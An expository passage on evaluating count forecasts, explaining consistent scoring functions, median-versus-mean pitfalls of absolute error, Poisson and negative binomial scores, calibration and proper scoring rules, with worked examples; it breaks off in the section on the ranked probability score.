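A score is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if no forecaster can expect to do better by reporting anything else. Squared error is consistent for the mean.

Absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising a forecast from a whole number m to m + 1 increases the absolute error by one if the count is m or less, and reduces it by one if the count is higher. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error until P(Y ≤ m) reaches one half, and the smallest m at which it does so is the median. The size of the counts above the median doesn't affect this result. If every day with more than 150 calls had twice as many, the mean would rise but the median would stay at 97.

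The quantile score, also called the pinball loss, extends this to other points of the distribution. For a level α between 0 and 1, the score adds α for each call by which the forecast is too low and 1 − α for each call by which it is too high. Its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the α-quantile, the smallest number that the count stays at or below with probability at least α. With α = 0.5, the score is half the absolute error.

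| Score | Number it rewards | Busy site (k = 10) | Poisson count with mean 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 100 | 0.4 |
| Absolute error | median | 97 | 0 |
| Quantile score, α = 0.8 | 80% quantile | 126 | 1 |
| Absolute percentage error | a reweighted median | about 85 | undefined |

The number in the last row is found by dividing the probability of each count by the count, rescaling the results so they sum to 1, and taking the median of the new distribution. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warns that this number is often far below the mean. In three of the four business surveys he collects, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error.

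### A pessimist with a better score than the statistician

Gneiting's paper simulates three forecasters who are not told which number to report. Each makes 100,000 forecasts of a daily asset value, generated as the square of a normal variable whose variance changes from day to day. The asset value has a long-run average of 1 and a very skewed distribution, with many values near zero and a few large ones. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

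| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Statistician who knows the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error (MAE) than the statistician, despite using no information about the day. Always forecasting zero gives an MAE equal to the average outcome, which is 1 here, and forecasting 0.05 gives nearly the same MAE. The statistician's average error is also large, at 97% of the mean outcome, because the outcomes are so widely spread around the mean.

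In the last row, the statistician knows beforehand that the score will be absolute error, and so reports the median, which for this distribution is 0.455 times the mean. This forecast easily beats the pessimist's. The statistician's knowledge was valuable, but the original evaluation scored forecasts of the mean as if they were forecasts of the median.

### Counts for which the best forecast is zero

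The choice between mean and median makes little difference at the two call sites. The median is 3% below the mean at the busy site, and both are 4 at the quiet site. The choice matters more for rarer events, because the median of a count is zero whenever the chance of no events is at least one half. For a Poisson count with mean μ, that chance is e^(−μ), so the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is zero when μ is below log 2, or about 0.69. For example, if a shop sells an average of two units of a product every three days and its daily sales are Poisson, it would minimize its expected absolute error by forecasting zero sales every day.

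Overdispersion raises the threshold. A negative binomial count is zero with probability (1 + μ/k)^(−k), so its median is zero up to a mean of

k(2^(1/k) − 1)

The median of a negative binomial distribution is zero when the mean is below a threshold that depends on the dispersion parameter k. The threshold is 0.72 for k = 10, close to the Poisson value of 0.69. It rises to 1 for k = 1 and 6.2 for k = 0.2. Bathroom tiles, which sell rarely but in large numbers, could plausibly have a k this low. If a shop sells an average of 4 tiles a day with k = 0.2, forecasting 4 gives an expected absolute error of 5.3, while forecasting zero gives 4.

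Two sales distributions can also have the same median but require different stock levels. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) compares a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial distribution of size 0.2, both with a mean of 0.4. The forecast that minimizes absolute error is zero for both, yet the chance of selling more than three units in a day is 34 times as high under the negative binomial (2.6%) as under the Poisson (0.08%).

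Two common measures rescale the MAE. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides it by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on past data, and the weighted percentage error divides total absolute error by total demand. As Kolassa points out, both are multiples of the MAE. The divisor is the same for every forecaster, so the median still scores best. A forecast of zero always has a weighted percentage error of 100%. Forecasting the true mean scores worse for both of Kolassa's products, at 134% and 161%.

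A forecast of zero can also score best on real data. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, tested forecasting methods on monthly demand for 1,046 car parts from an American manufacturer. Even with the least active parts excluded, these averaged about two and a half months between demands. For forecasts one month ahead, predicting zero for every part gave the lowest MASE, about half that of a Poisson model with a constant mean. The best of the other methods improved on that model by only about 23%. They observed that acting on this ranking would mean holding no safety stock for any part. When they totalled demand over the six test months, several of the other methods beat the zero forecast, because a six-month total is much less likely to be zero.

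The problem also affects how models are trained, since many learn by minimizing an error measure on past data. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with 13 different objectives on more than 60,000 retail series. Where sales were sparse, training on absolute error produced forecasts that were too low, and training on squared error produced forecasts that were too high. For objectives that target the mean, training separately on each kind of product removed the bias caused by pooling them. For the other objectives, a better model cannot remove all of the bias, because even an exact forecast of the median is too low.

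### A network that forecast three quarters of demand

The Shanghai bike-sharing study by Pang and colleagues shows how an evaluation based on MAE can miss a large shortfall. They used 20 days of records from December 2022 to forecast the number of bike trips starting near each metro station in the next hour. The 342 stations averaged 1.9 departures per station per hour, and 41% of station-hours had none.

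Pang and colleagues' statistical model took each station's usual pattern over the day, pulled it towards the pattern of the whole network where the station had little data, and scaled the result by how busy recent hours had been. They compared it with a long short-term memory network, a neural network designed for sequences, which also received counts of metro passengers. They scored both models on six days held out from training.

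| | Statistical model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.068 | 1.072 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.580 | 1.693 |
| Bias ratio | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The bias ratio is the sum of the forecasts divided by the sum of the observed counts. The two MAEs differ by less than half a percent, but an operator who relied on the network's forecasts would have supplied bikes for about a quarter fewer trips than people took.

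Pang and colleagues trace the shortfall to the way they trained the network. It minimized squared error on the logarithm of one plus the count, so it learned the mean of the logarithms. Converting that back into a count gives a number below the mean count. For Poisson counts with means of 1.9 and 0.5, a perfectly trained network of this kind would forecast 1.57 and 0.37, which are 18% and 26% too low. The effect almost disappears for large counts. When the same type of network forecast the total for all stations, which averaged 587 departures an hour, its forecasts came to 95% of demand. The period was unusual because a wave of COVID-19 had caused travel to collapse, but the difference between the station forecasts and the total fits the explanation well.

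Training on logarithms created the bias, and scoring by MAE did not reveal it. The bias ratio reveals this kind of error much faster than the average squared or absolute error does. At the busy site, a forecast of 90 differs from the average count by two standard errors after about 44 days, compared with 176 days using squared error and 2,500 using absolute error. The ratio is still noisy over a short record. With k = 10, a perfect forecaster's ratio has a standard error of about 6% after 30 days at the busy site and 11% at the quiet one.

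A ratio of 1 doesn't prove skill, however. Someone who forecasts 100 calls every day, icy or dry, will have a ratio near 1. In Shanghai, averaging the two models' forecasts gave a lower MAE and a lower squared error than either model alone, although the averaged forecasts totalled only 86% of demand. A low ratio isn't always a fault either, because the ratio tests forecasts of the mean, and correct medians of skewed counts usually add up to less than total demand.

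### When too few costs more than too many

When a unit too many costs exactly as much as a unit too few, the cost is proportional to the absolute error, and the median is the right number to act on. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, therefore goes too far in calling the MAE and its scaled versions "inherently unsuitable for count data". Suppose a bakery sells a particular cake at a Poisson rate of 0.4 a day, throws away what it doesn't sell, and loses as much on a wasted cake as on a missed sale. Baking none costs it the equivalent of 0.4 cakes a day on average and baking one costs 0.74, so baking none is the correct decision, even though zero would be a poor estimate of demand.

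Costs are rarely so balanced. Let u be the cost of each unit short and o the cost of each unit to spare. Raising the provision from q to q + 1 wastes o if the count is q or less, and saves u if the count is higher. The expected change in cost is

o P(Y ≤ q) − u P(Y > q)

which is negative as long as P(Y ≤ q) is below u/(u + o). The best provision is therefore the first number for which

P(Y ≤ q) ≥ u/(u + o)

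If an unhandled call and idle capacity for one call cost the same, the best provision is the median. If each call the busy site can't handle costs four times as much as idle capacity for one call, the best provision is the 80% quantile. This is 126 calls under the negative binomial distribution with k = 10, but a manager who assumed Poisson counts would choose 108.

| Provision at the busy site | Expected daily cost, at 4 to 1 | MAE if scored as a forecast |
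|---|---|---|
| 97 (median) | 69.7 | 26.1 |
| 100 (mean) | 65.6 | 26.2 |
| 108 (80% quantile, assuming Poisson) | 57.1 | 27.7 |
| 126 (80% quantile, k = 10) | 50.0 | 35.6 |

One unit of cost is the cost of leaving capacity for one call idle. Providing for 108 calls costs 14% more than providing for 126, and it leaves the site short on 36% of days instead of 20%. Ranking the four provisions by MAE exactly reverses their ranking by cost.

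Scoring only the central forecasts would not help either. Suppose one forecaster believes that the counts are Poisson, another knows that k = 10, and both report a mean of 100. Their MAEs are identical every day, even though the staffing levels they would recommend differ by 18 calls. To tell them apart, the manager has to ask both for the 80% quantile and use the quantile score with α = 0.8, which is the cost in the table divided by five. At a cost ratio of 19 to 1, which may be more realistic for an emergency line, they would recommend staffing for about 117 and 160 calls respectively. At the quiet site, the Poisson assumption does no harm at 4 to 1, because both distributions have an 80% quantile of 6.

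Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on a logistics company's spare-parts data and found that more accurate forecasts tended to give worse service. They fed each method's forecasts into the same stocking rule and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every item on it was available. Across the methods, the rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.56 (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26). The methods with the lowest errors tended to have little bias or to forecast too low, while methods designed for intermittent demand predicted too much demand during quiet periods and so built up more stock.

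This result shows that the accuracy measure favoured low forecasts in a business where shortages were the main concern. It doesn't show that the over-forecasters were more skilful, because holding more stock improves service whatever the quality of the forecast. Chin and colleagues also note that the closest earlier study, of smoother retail sales, found a weakly positive link between accuracy and inventory performance.

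The choice of measure may matter less for other kinds of data. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between measures in the average ranking of forecasting methods. Small discrepancies are expected when distributions are close to symmetric, because the mean and median then nearly coincide. The two differ more when counts are sparse or strongly overdispersed.

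### Means add up across sites, medians do not

Organizations often need forecasts both for individual sites and for their total. The mean of the total is always the sum of the site means, even if the sites are busy on the same days, but the median of the total can differ from the sum of the site medians. Suppose 40 rural ambulance stations each independently receive a Poisson number of calls with a mean of 0.5 per shift. The median for every station is zero, but the median of the total is 20. A regional manager who added up station forecasts chosen for their low MAE would therefore forecast zero calls for the region.

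The gap between the sum of the sites' medians and the median of their total depends on how the sites vary together, so no fixed correction can close it. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two series that each follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2. Each has a median of 1.678, so the medians sum to 3.356. The median of the total is 3.672 if the series are uncorrelated, about 3.42 if their correlation is 0.78, and about 3.83 if it is −0.66. The mean of the total is 4 in every case.

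High quantiles, by contrast, usually add up to more than the combined sites need. Two independent busy sites that plan separately at 4 to 1 need capacity for 126 calls each, or 252 in all. If they share staff, about 238 is enough, because a bad day at one site often coincides with an ordinary day at the other. A company that wants site forecasts to add up to its regional forecast should therefore ask for means, and calculate quantiles separately at each level where someone makes a decision.

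### Measuring errors against an estimated mean

As an alternative remedy, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014) argue in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* that if the aim is to forecast the underlying rate, evaluators should compare the forecast with an estimate of that rate instead of with the count. They can adapt any existing measure this way. The mean-based MAE, for instance, is the average distance between the forecasts and the estimated mean.

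They tested the idea on simulated products with known rates. In one simulation, demand occurred in 20% of periods and was almost always for a single unit. They compared a forecast of zero with two standard methods, exponential smoothing and Croston's method. Exponential smoothing averages past counts, giving more weight to recent ones. Croston's method separately smooths the size of demands and the gaps between them.

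| Forecast | MAE against the counts | MAE against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Croston's method | 0.318 | 0.032 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.321 | 0.074 |

The forecast of zero ranks first when scored against the counts but last, by a wide margin, when scored against the mean. It should rank last if the purpose is to estimate demand.

Outside a simulation, however, the mean has to be estimated, and the result depends on how this is done. Prestwich and colleagues applied mean-based measures to two years of monthly demand for 8,727 spare parts. The measures often failed to give the ranking they expected, which they traced to parts whose average demand had changed greatly between the first year and the second. They discarded every part whose average had more than tripled or fallen by more than two thirds, which left 2,202. Even then, one of their measures gave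 an unexpected ranking when they treated the mean as constant. They also estimated the means from all 24 months, including the 12 on which they judged the forecasts.

An evaluator who estimates the mean poorly can penalize a forecaster for being right. In the example of icy and dry winter days, an evaluator who doesn't know about the ice would estimate a mean of 100. Someone who always forecasts 100 then has a mean-based error of zero, while someone who correctly forecasts 120 or 80 each day has an error of 20.

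Something similar happened in one of the paper's simulations, where demand came in streaks, with a 70% chance of a sale after a period with a sale and a 30% chance after a period without one. Exponential smoothing follows streaks, and it had a lower mean squared error against the actual counts than Croston's method. Its error of 0.245 was also slightly lower than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of the true long-run mean would have scored. Prestwich and colleagues nevertheless took the ranking as evidence that squared error was unreliable. The mean-based measures reversed the ranking because they compared every forecast with the long-run mean.

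Mean-based measures are therefore most useful in simulations, where the evaluator knows the rate in every period. With real counts, the evaluator can avoid estimating the mean by using a score that is consistent for it. Squared error is the most familiar such score.

### What to ask before scoring

Gneiting advises telling forecasters, before they forecast, either how they will be scored or which quantity to report. The choice of quantity should depend on the forecast's purpose. If people will add the number to others, multiply it by a price or use it as an estimate of total demand, evaluators should ask for the mean, score it with a function that is consistent for the mean, and also publish the bias ratio. If the number will set a level of stock or staff, they should find out the cost of each unit short (u) and each unit left over (o), ask for the quantile at level u/(u + o), and score it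 with the quantile score at that level. A forecast that serves both purposes needs two numbers, which the forecaster should be free to make different.

If the forecasts already exist and nobody specified whether they should be means, medians or other quantiles, the evaluator should ask how the forecaster produced them. A model trained to minimize absolute error estimates the median, and one trained on the logarithms of counts estimates something below the mean. If the forecaster can't say which number the forecasts represent, a difference in MAE between two sets of forecasts may show only that they estimate different quantities.

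## Scoring forecasts of the expected count

Squared error belongs to a family of scores for which forecasting the mean gives the best expected score. These scores can rank the same forecasts differently because they give different weights to errors at low and high rates.

### The general form

Take any convex function G, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, and let G′ be its slope. The score for a forecast f when the count turns out to be y is

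S(f, y) = G(y) − G(f) − G′(f)(y − f)

Geometrically, the score is the vertical gap at y between the curve and its tangent at f, so it is zero when the forecast equals the count and never negative. Under weak conditions, every consistent scoring function for a mean has this form, apart from terms that depend only on y. Gneiting traces the result to Savage (1971).

Two lines show why the true mean μ has the best expected score:

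E S(f, Y) = E G(Y) − G(f) − G′(f)(μ − f)

E S(f, Y) − E S(μ, Y) = G(μ) − G(f) − G′(f)(μ − f) ≥ 0

The right-hand side of the second line is again a gap between the curve and its tangent, this time at μ. It is the increase in expected loss from forecasting f instead of μ, and it doesn't depend on the variance of the counts.

Choosing G(x) = x² gives y² − f² − 2f(y − f), which is the squared error (y − f)². Choosing G(x) = x log x − x, whose slope is log x, gives

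f − y log f + (y log y − y)

The part in brackets is the same for every forecaster, so it can't affect a comparison. Dropping it leaves the Poisson score, f − y log f. Keeping it and doubling the whole expression gives the Poisson deviance, 2[y log(y/f) − y + f].

The name comes from the Poisson distribution, because minus the logarithm of a Poisson probability with mean f equals f − y log f plus a term that depends only on y. But the two-line proof assumes nothing about the distribution except its mean. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to seismologists, who have long compared forecasts by their Poisson likelihoods. Those comparisons remain valid for overdispersed counts. Some other tests need the Poisson assumption because they check whether the observed counts are plausible Poisson draws around the forecast,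 so a forecast with perfect expected counts can fail them. At the busy site with k = 10, the daily count would fall outside the central 95% range of a Poisson distribution with the correct mean on about 55% of days.

The Poisson score also removes the reward for forecasting zero. A zero forecast scores 0 if no events occur, but receives an infinite penalty if even one does.

### A 10% miss at the busy and quiet sites

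The table gives the expected daily scores of a correct forecast and of one that is 10% too high.

| | Busy, Poisson | Busy, k = 10 | Quiet, Poisson | Quiet, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, correct forecast | 100 | 1,100 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Squared error, 10% too high | 200 | 1,200 | 4.16 | 5.76 |
| Poisson deviance, correct forecast | 1.00 | 10.84 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| Poisson deviance, 10% too high | 1.94 | 11.77 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

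At the busy site, overdispersion raises the deviance of a correct forecast almost elevenfold. An analyst who expects a deviance of about 1 could mistake this for bad forecasting. The cost of the 10% miss stays at 0.94, however. (In the shorter form, f − y log f, even the level stays the same, since its expected value depends only on the mean.)

Overdispersion makes the difference between the two forecasts noisier. The daily difference in deviance has a standard deviation of 1.9 with Poisson counts and 6.3 with k = 10. At the busy site with k = 10, the manager needs about 180 independent days for the average difference to reach two standard errors, compared with 176 for squared error. A forecast of 90 requires about 170 days, so the Poisson score doesn't have the extreme asymmetry of absolute error.

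Squared error and the Poisson score perform so similarly here because the forecasts never change. For two fixed forecasts, the difference between their scores is a constant minus a multiple of y, whatever G is. Under any consistent score, the forecast with the better average score therefore depends only on whether the average count is above or below a break-even point between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 100 and 110, the break-even point is 105 under squared error and 104.9 under the Poisson score. The choice of G starts to matter when an evaluation combines periods or sites with different rates.

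### Matching the score to the variance

A small miss of δ raises the expected score by about ½G″(μ)δ², where G″ is the curvature of G. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so it penalizes a miss of five calls equally at any rate. The Poisson score has curvature 1/μ. Choosing G(x) = −log x gives curvature 1/μ² and the gamma-type score log f + y/f, known in finance as QLIKE. Squared error penalizes a 10% miss at the busy site 625 times as heavily as one at the quiet site. The Poisson score penalizes it 25 times as heavily, and the gamma-type score penalizes both misses equally.

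If a forecast has a clear purpose and the loss from its errors is known, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a user guide to consistent scores, recommends using that loss as the score. Otherwise, a sensible aim is to choose a score that reveals real differences between forecasts as soon as possible.

Suppose one forecast is right and the other is off by a small amount δ in a period where the count has variance V. With curvature w, the expected difference between their scores is ½wδ², and its standard deviation is wδ√V. When an evaluator adds up many periods, the signal is strongest relative to the noise if w is proportional to 1/V. This is the same weighting that statisticians use to average measurements of unequal precision. The best G therefore has a curvature proportional to 1 divided by the variance law:

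| Variance of the count | Matching score, without terms in y only |
|---|---|
| Constant | f² − 2yf (squared error) |
| Proportional to μ | f − y log f (Poisson) |
| Proportional to μ^p, with p between 1 and 2 | f^(2−p)/(2 − p) + y f^(1−p)/(p − 1) |
| Proportional to μ² | log f + y/f (gamma-type) |
| μ + μ²/k | (y + k) log(f + k) − y log f (negative binomial) |

The Poisson score suits counts whose variance is proportional to the mean, such as calls or sales that arrive in batches. The power-law score would suit New York's 311 calls, with p = 1.21. The evaluator has to fix k for the negative binomial score in advance and use the same value for every forecaster. A wrong k makes the comparison somewhat less efficient, but the true mean still has the best expected score.

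Imagine a region with one busy site and 25 quiet ones, so that each group receives 100 calls a day in total. One forecaster is right everywhere, and another is 10% too high everywhere. If counts are independent across sites and days, the approximate number of days needed to reach two standard errors is:

| Score | Poisson counts | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15 | 163 |
| Poisson | 8 | 50 |
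| Gamma-type | 15 | 21 |
| Negative binomial, k = 10 | 13 | 20 |

With k = 10, squared error wastes most of the evidence from the quiet sites, because noise from the busy one swamps it.

The gamma-type score does nearly as well as the negative binomial score in this example, but it handles zeros badly. Its full form contains log y, which is undefined for a count of zero. Without that term the score is defined, but on a day with no events it falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero. Cutting a forecast from 0.01 to 0.001 improves the score by 2.3 on such a day but worsens it by about 898 on a day with one event, so a few rare events can decide the comparison. The variance also isn't close to μ² at low rates, because the Poisson part dominates. The negative binomial score avoids both problems because it behaves like the Poisson score at low rates and like the gamma-type score at high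 ones.

### Evidence from simulations

Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, tested how often different consistent scores detect the better of two forecasts of the daily variance of an asset's returns. Nobody observes this variance directly, so evaluators compare the forecasts with a noisy measurement such as the squared return. Patton and Sheppard simulated returns whose variance changed from day to day. One forecast followed the true variance, and the other followed a model in which shocks faded too fast or too slowly. They added a small random error to both forecasts.

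The gamma-type score, or one close to it, detected the difference most often in every setting except the shortest sample with the noisiest measurements. Scores that give more weight to high values detected it much less often. Patton and Sheppard expected squared error to do even worse on real returns, which have more extreme values than the simulated ones.

This agrees with the inverse-variance rule, because the square of a normally distributed return has a variance proportional to the square of its mean, the relationship the gamma-type score matches. The simulation therefore supports matching the score to the variance, but not using the gamma-type score for Poisson-like counts.

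A simulation in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* also used gamma-distributed outcomes, and compared a well-specified model with a constant forecast. The estimated difference stabilized fastest under the gamma-type score, with the Poisson score close behind, while a few extreme outcomes disrupted the estimate under squared error. The guide warns that small changes to the simulated data could change these results a good deal, and its authors know of no general theorem about which score is most efficient. The inverse-variance rule applies only to small errors in one of the forecasts. Neither simulation used counts, so the case for the Poisson and negative binomial scores rests mainly on the calculation.

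Rankings can differ on real counts too. scikit-learn's *Poisson regression and non-normal loss*, a worked example for users of the machine-learning library, forecasts claims on French motor insurance policies, which average about 0.1 a year. The example fits three models and compares them with a constant forecast on policies held out from training:

| Forecast | Poisson deviance | Mean squared error |
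|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.625 | 0.564 |
| Linear regression | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| Poisson regression | 0.594 | 0.560 |
| Boosted trees | 0.575 | 0.566 |

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, have the best deviance but a worse squared error than the constant forecast. This is probably because the trees make higher forecasts for the riskiest policies, where squared error gives relatively more weight to a miss than deviance does. Their forecasts also add up to 2.2% more claims than occurred.

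The linear regression's deviance makes the model look slightly better than it is. The regression forecast zero or less for 595 of the 223,745 test policies, and the example leaves these out because the deviance is undefined for them. A fairer evaluation would require every forecaster to give positive forecasts, or set a minimum forecast in advance.

### Five forecasts of Italian earthquakes

Earthquake counts in Italy are a demanding test for scores of mean forecasts because almost every count is zero. Brehmer and colleagues divided the country and its surroundings into 8,993 cells. For each of 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020, five models forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each cell over the next seven days.

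Two of the models, LM and FCM, treat each earthquake as a possible trigger for others. A third, LG, builds on a method for estimating short-term earthquake probabilities. The other two, SMA and LRWA, are weighted averages of these three. SMA sets the weights from past likelihoods, and LRWA sets them by logistic regression. Brehmer and colleagues added up each model's scores over the cells for each day, then averaged the daily totals.

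| Model | Poisson score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

LRWA has the best Poisson score, but its lead over LM is small enough to be due to chance. LM has the best squared error. The evaluation covers almost 50 million combinations of cell and day but only 262 distinct earthquakes, each of which falls into seven overlapping forecast periods.

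LM generally makes the highest forecasts. It usually scores worst in weeks without an earthquake and often scores best in weeks with one. Squared error favours it because that score is most sensitive to the few cells where the expected count is relatively high, typically after a large earthquake.

### Elementary scores and the Murphy diagram

When two scores rank forecasts differently, elementary scores help show at which decision thresholds each forecast does well. Suppose an emergency service calls in an extra crew whenever it expects more than θ calls, where θ is the cost of the crew divided by its benefit per call. The elementary score for that threshold is |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the count y, and zero otherwise. It measures how much the service lost by acting on the forecast instead of the count, in units of the benefit per call. With θ = 105, a forecast of 110 and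 a count of 93, the service calls in a crew it didn't need and the score is 12.

Every consistent score for the mean is a weighted sum of elementary scores over all thresholds θ, with weights G″(θ). Forecasts of 100 and 110 lead to different decisions only if θ is between 100 and 110. If the true rate is 100 and θ is 105, the forecast of 110 scores 5 worse on average. Summing these differences over all thresholds from 100 to 110 with the constant weight 2 gives 100, the extra squared error. The weight 1/θ gives 0.47, the extra Poisson score.

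A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score against the threshold θ. If one forecast has the lowest curve at every threshold, it also has the lowest average score under every consistent scoring function, whatever the choice of G. If the curves cross, the choice of forecast depends on which thresholds matter.

For the Italian forecasts, the curves cross, and Brehmer and colleagues found that each of the five models was best over some range of thresholds. LM did particularly well at high thresholds, while LRWA did well throughout. They drew the diagram with θ on a logarithmic scale, which makes the area under each curve equal to the model's Poisson score. Thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01 then take up as much width as those from 0.1 to 1, whereas squared error gives the higher range 100 times as much weight as the lower one.

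Brehmer and colleagues argue that the Poisson score is more relevant for earthquakes, because precautions are worthwhile even at very low expected counts. A precaution that costs a thousandth of what it would save per earthquake is worthwhile above a threshold of 0.001 expected earthquakes. Their cost model is deliberately crude, but the argument is convincing for decisions of this kind. An evaluator with one precaution in mind could read the diagram at that precaution's threshold.

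### Checking calibration

A low score doesn't show whether forecasts of the mean are calibrated. They are calibrated if the counts average 100 across all periods with a forecast of 100, and likewise for every other forecast value. Calibration is a stricter requirement than a bias ratio of 1. On the winter days whose rate is 120 if icy and 80 if dry, a forecaster who predicts 140 for icy days and 60 for dry days has a bias ratio of 1 because the errors cancel. Grouping the days by forecast shows that the high forecasts are 20 too high and the low ones 20 too low.

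When forecasts take many values, an evaluator can sort them, divide them into groups of equal size and plot the average observed count in each group against the average forecast. This plot is called a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it indicate forecasts that are too high, and points above it indicate forecasts that are too low. But the result can depend on the choice of groups.

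Isotonic regression chooses the groups automatically, assuming only that a higher forecast should never go with a lower expected count. It sorts the counts by their forecasts and starts with each count as its own group. Whenever the average of one group exceeds the average of the next, it merges the two, and it repeats this until the averages never fall. Suppose the forecasts are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the counts are 1, 4, 2, 7 and 6. The counts 4 and 2 are out of order, as are 7 and 6, so each pair is averaged and the recalibrated forecasts are 1, 3, 3, 6.5 and 6.5. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) notes that the result is the same whether the regression minimizes squared error or another standard deviance, such as the Poisson deviance, so the same reliability curve applies to all of them.

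Even a perfect forecaster's curve will deviate from the diagonal by chance. At the busy site with k = 10, the average of a group of 30 days has a standard error of about 6 calls. An evaluator who assumed Poisson counts would calculate a standard error of 1.8 calls and find miscalibration where there was none. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) provides bands that contain all the true means at once at a chosen confidence level, for negative binomial as well as Poisson counts.

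### Splitting the score

Recalibration also makes it possible to see why a forecast scores badly. The evaluator calculates three average scores, for the original forecasts, for the recalibrated ones and for a constant forecast equal to the overall average count. Then:

- Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. It is the part that relabelling the forecasts could remove.
- Discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, and measures how well the forecasts separate busy periods from quiet ones.
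- Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, which is the same for every forecaster.

The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For the winter days, with Poisson counts at each rate, the expected values are:

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error: always 100 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Squared error: 60 or 140 | 400 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
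| Squared error: 80 or 120 | 0 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Poisson deviance: always 100 | 0 | 0 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Poisson deviance: 60 or 140 | 4.52 | 4.03 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Poisson deviance: 80 or 120 | 0 | 4.03 | 5.03 | 1.00 |

The forecaster who predicts 60 or 140 scores no better than one who always predicts 100, and scores slightly worse on the Poisson deviance. But the first forecaster distinguishes icy days from dry ones perfectly, and moving each forecast halfway back to 100 would make it ideal. No such simple adjustment would fix the constant forecast, because it is the same for both kinds of day.

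*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* reports a similar case with the costs of workers' compensation claims. A regression trained on the logarithm of the cost had a gamma deviance of 11.8, far worse than a constant forecast's 5.04. Its discrimination was 1.52, close to the best model's 1.63, but its miscalibration was 8.25. A simple correction reduced the miscalibration to 0.31 and the deviance to 3.83. As with the bike-sharing network in Shanghai, the problem came from training on logarithms and converting back.

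Isotonic regression fits some of the noise in the counts, so even perfect forecasts will show a little miscalibration and useless forecasts will show a little discrimination. Both effects shrink as the record gets longer.

For the Italian earthquakes, Brehmer and colleagues found that LM was well calibrated, with a reliability curve mostly inside the 90% band expected from chance. No earthquakes occurred where its forecasts were below about 3 in a million, so those forecasts were too high. The curves for FCM, LG and SMA often fell outside their bands. Apart from FCM, which often made extremely low forecasts, the models tended to predict too many earthquakes where their forecasts were low and too few where they were high.

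LG's poor Poisson score came mainly from weak discrimination between cells and periods. The model did well in quiet times and worst during the 2009 and 2016 earthquake sequences in central Italy. When Brehmer and colleagues scored only the forecast totals for the whole region, the five models ranked in the same order, but LG's main weakness became miscalibration. They prefer to score individual cells, because a model that forecasts too many earthquakes in one area and too few in another can still get the total right.

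## Scoring a forecast of the whole distribution

Two forecasters at the busy site might both predict a mean of 100 calls a day, one assuming Poisson counts and the other knowing that k = 10. The first expects 150 calls or more about once in 500,000 days, while the second expects that many on 8% of days. Scores for forecasts of the mean can't distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to score the whole predictive distribution to tell them apart.

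### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predictive distribution based on the observed count. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest.

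Some scores that seem natural fail this test. Suppose a site has a 30% chance of a busy day, and the penalty for a forecast is the distance between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a busy day and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, so the forecaster minimizes it by stating zero. Held and Meyer advise against this score for that reason. Squaring the distance fixes the problem, because the expected penalty is then lowest at p = 0.3.

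### Three scores for counts

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count y:

log score = −log p(y)

A probability of 10% scores 2.3 and a probability of 1% scores 4.6. If the true probabilities are q(j), reporting p(j) instead raises the expected score by Σ q(j) log(q(j)/p(j)). This sum is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

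The ranked probability score (RPS) uses cumulative probabilities. Let F(j) be the forecast probability of j events or fewer, and let 1{y ≤ j} be 1 if the observed count is j or fewer and 0 otherwise. Then

RPS = Σ (F(j) − 1{y ≤ j})²

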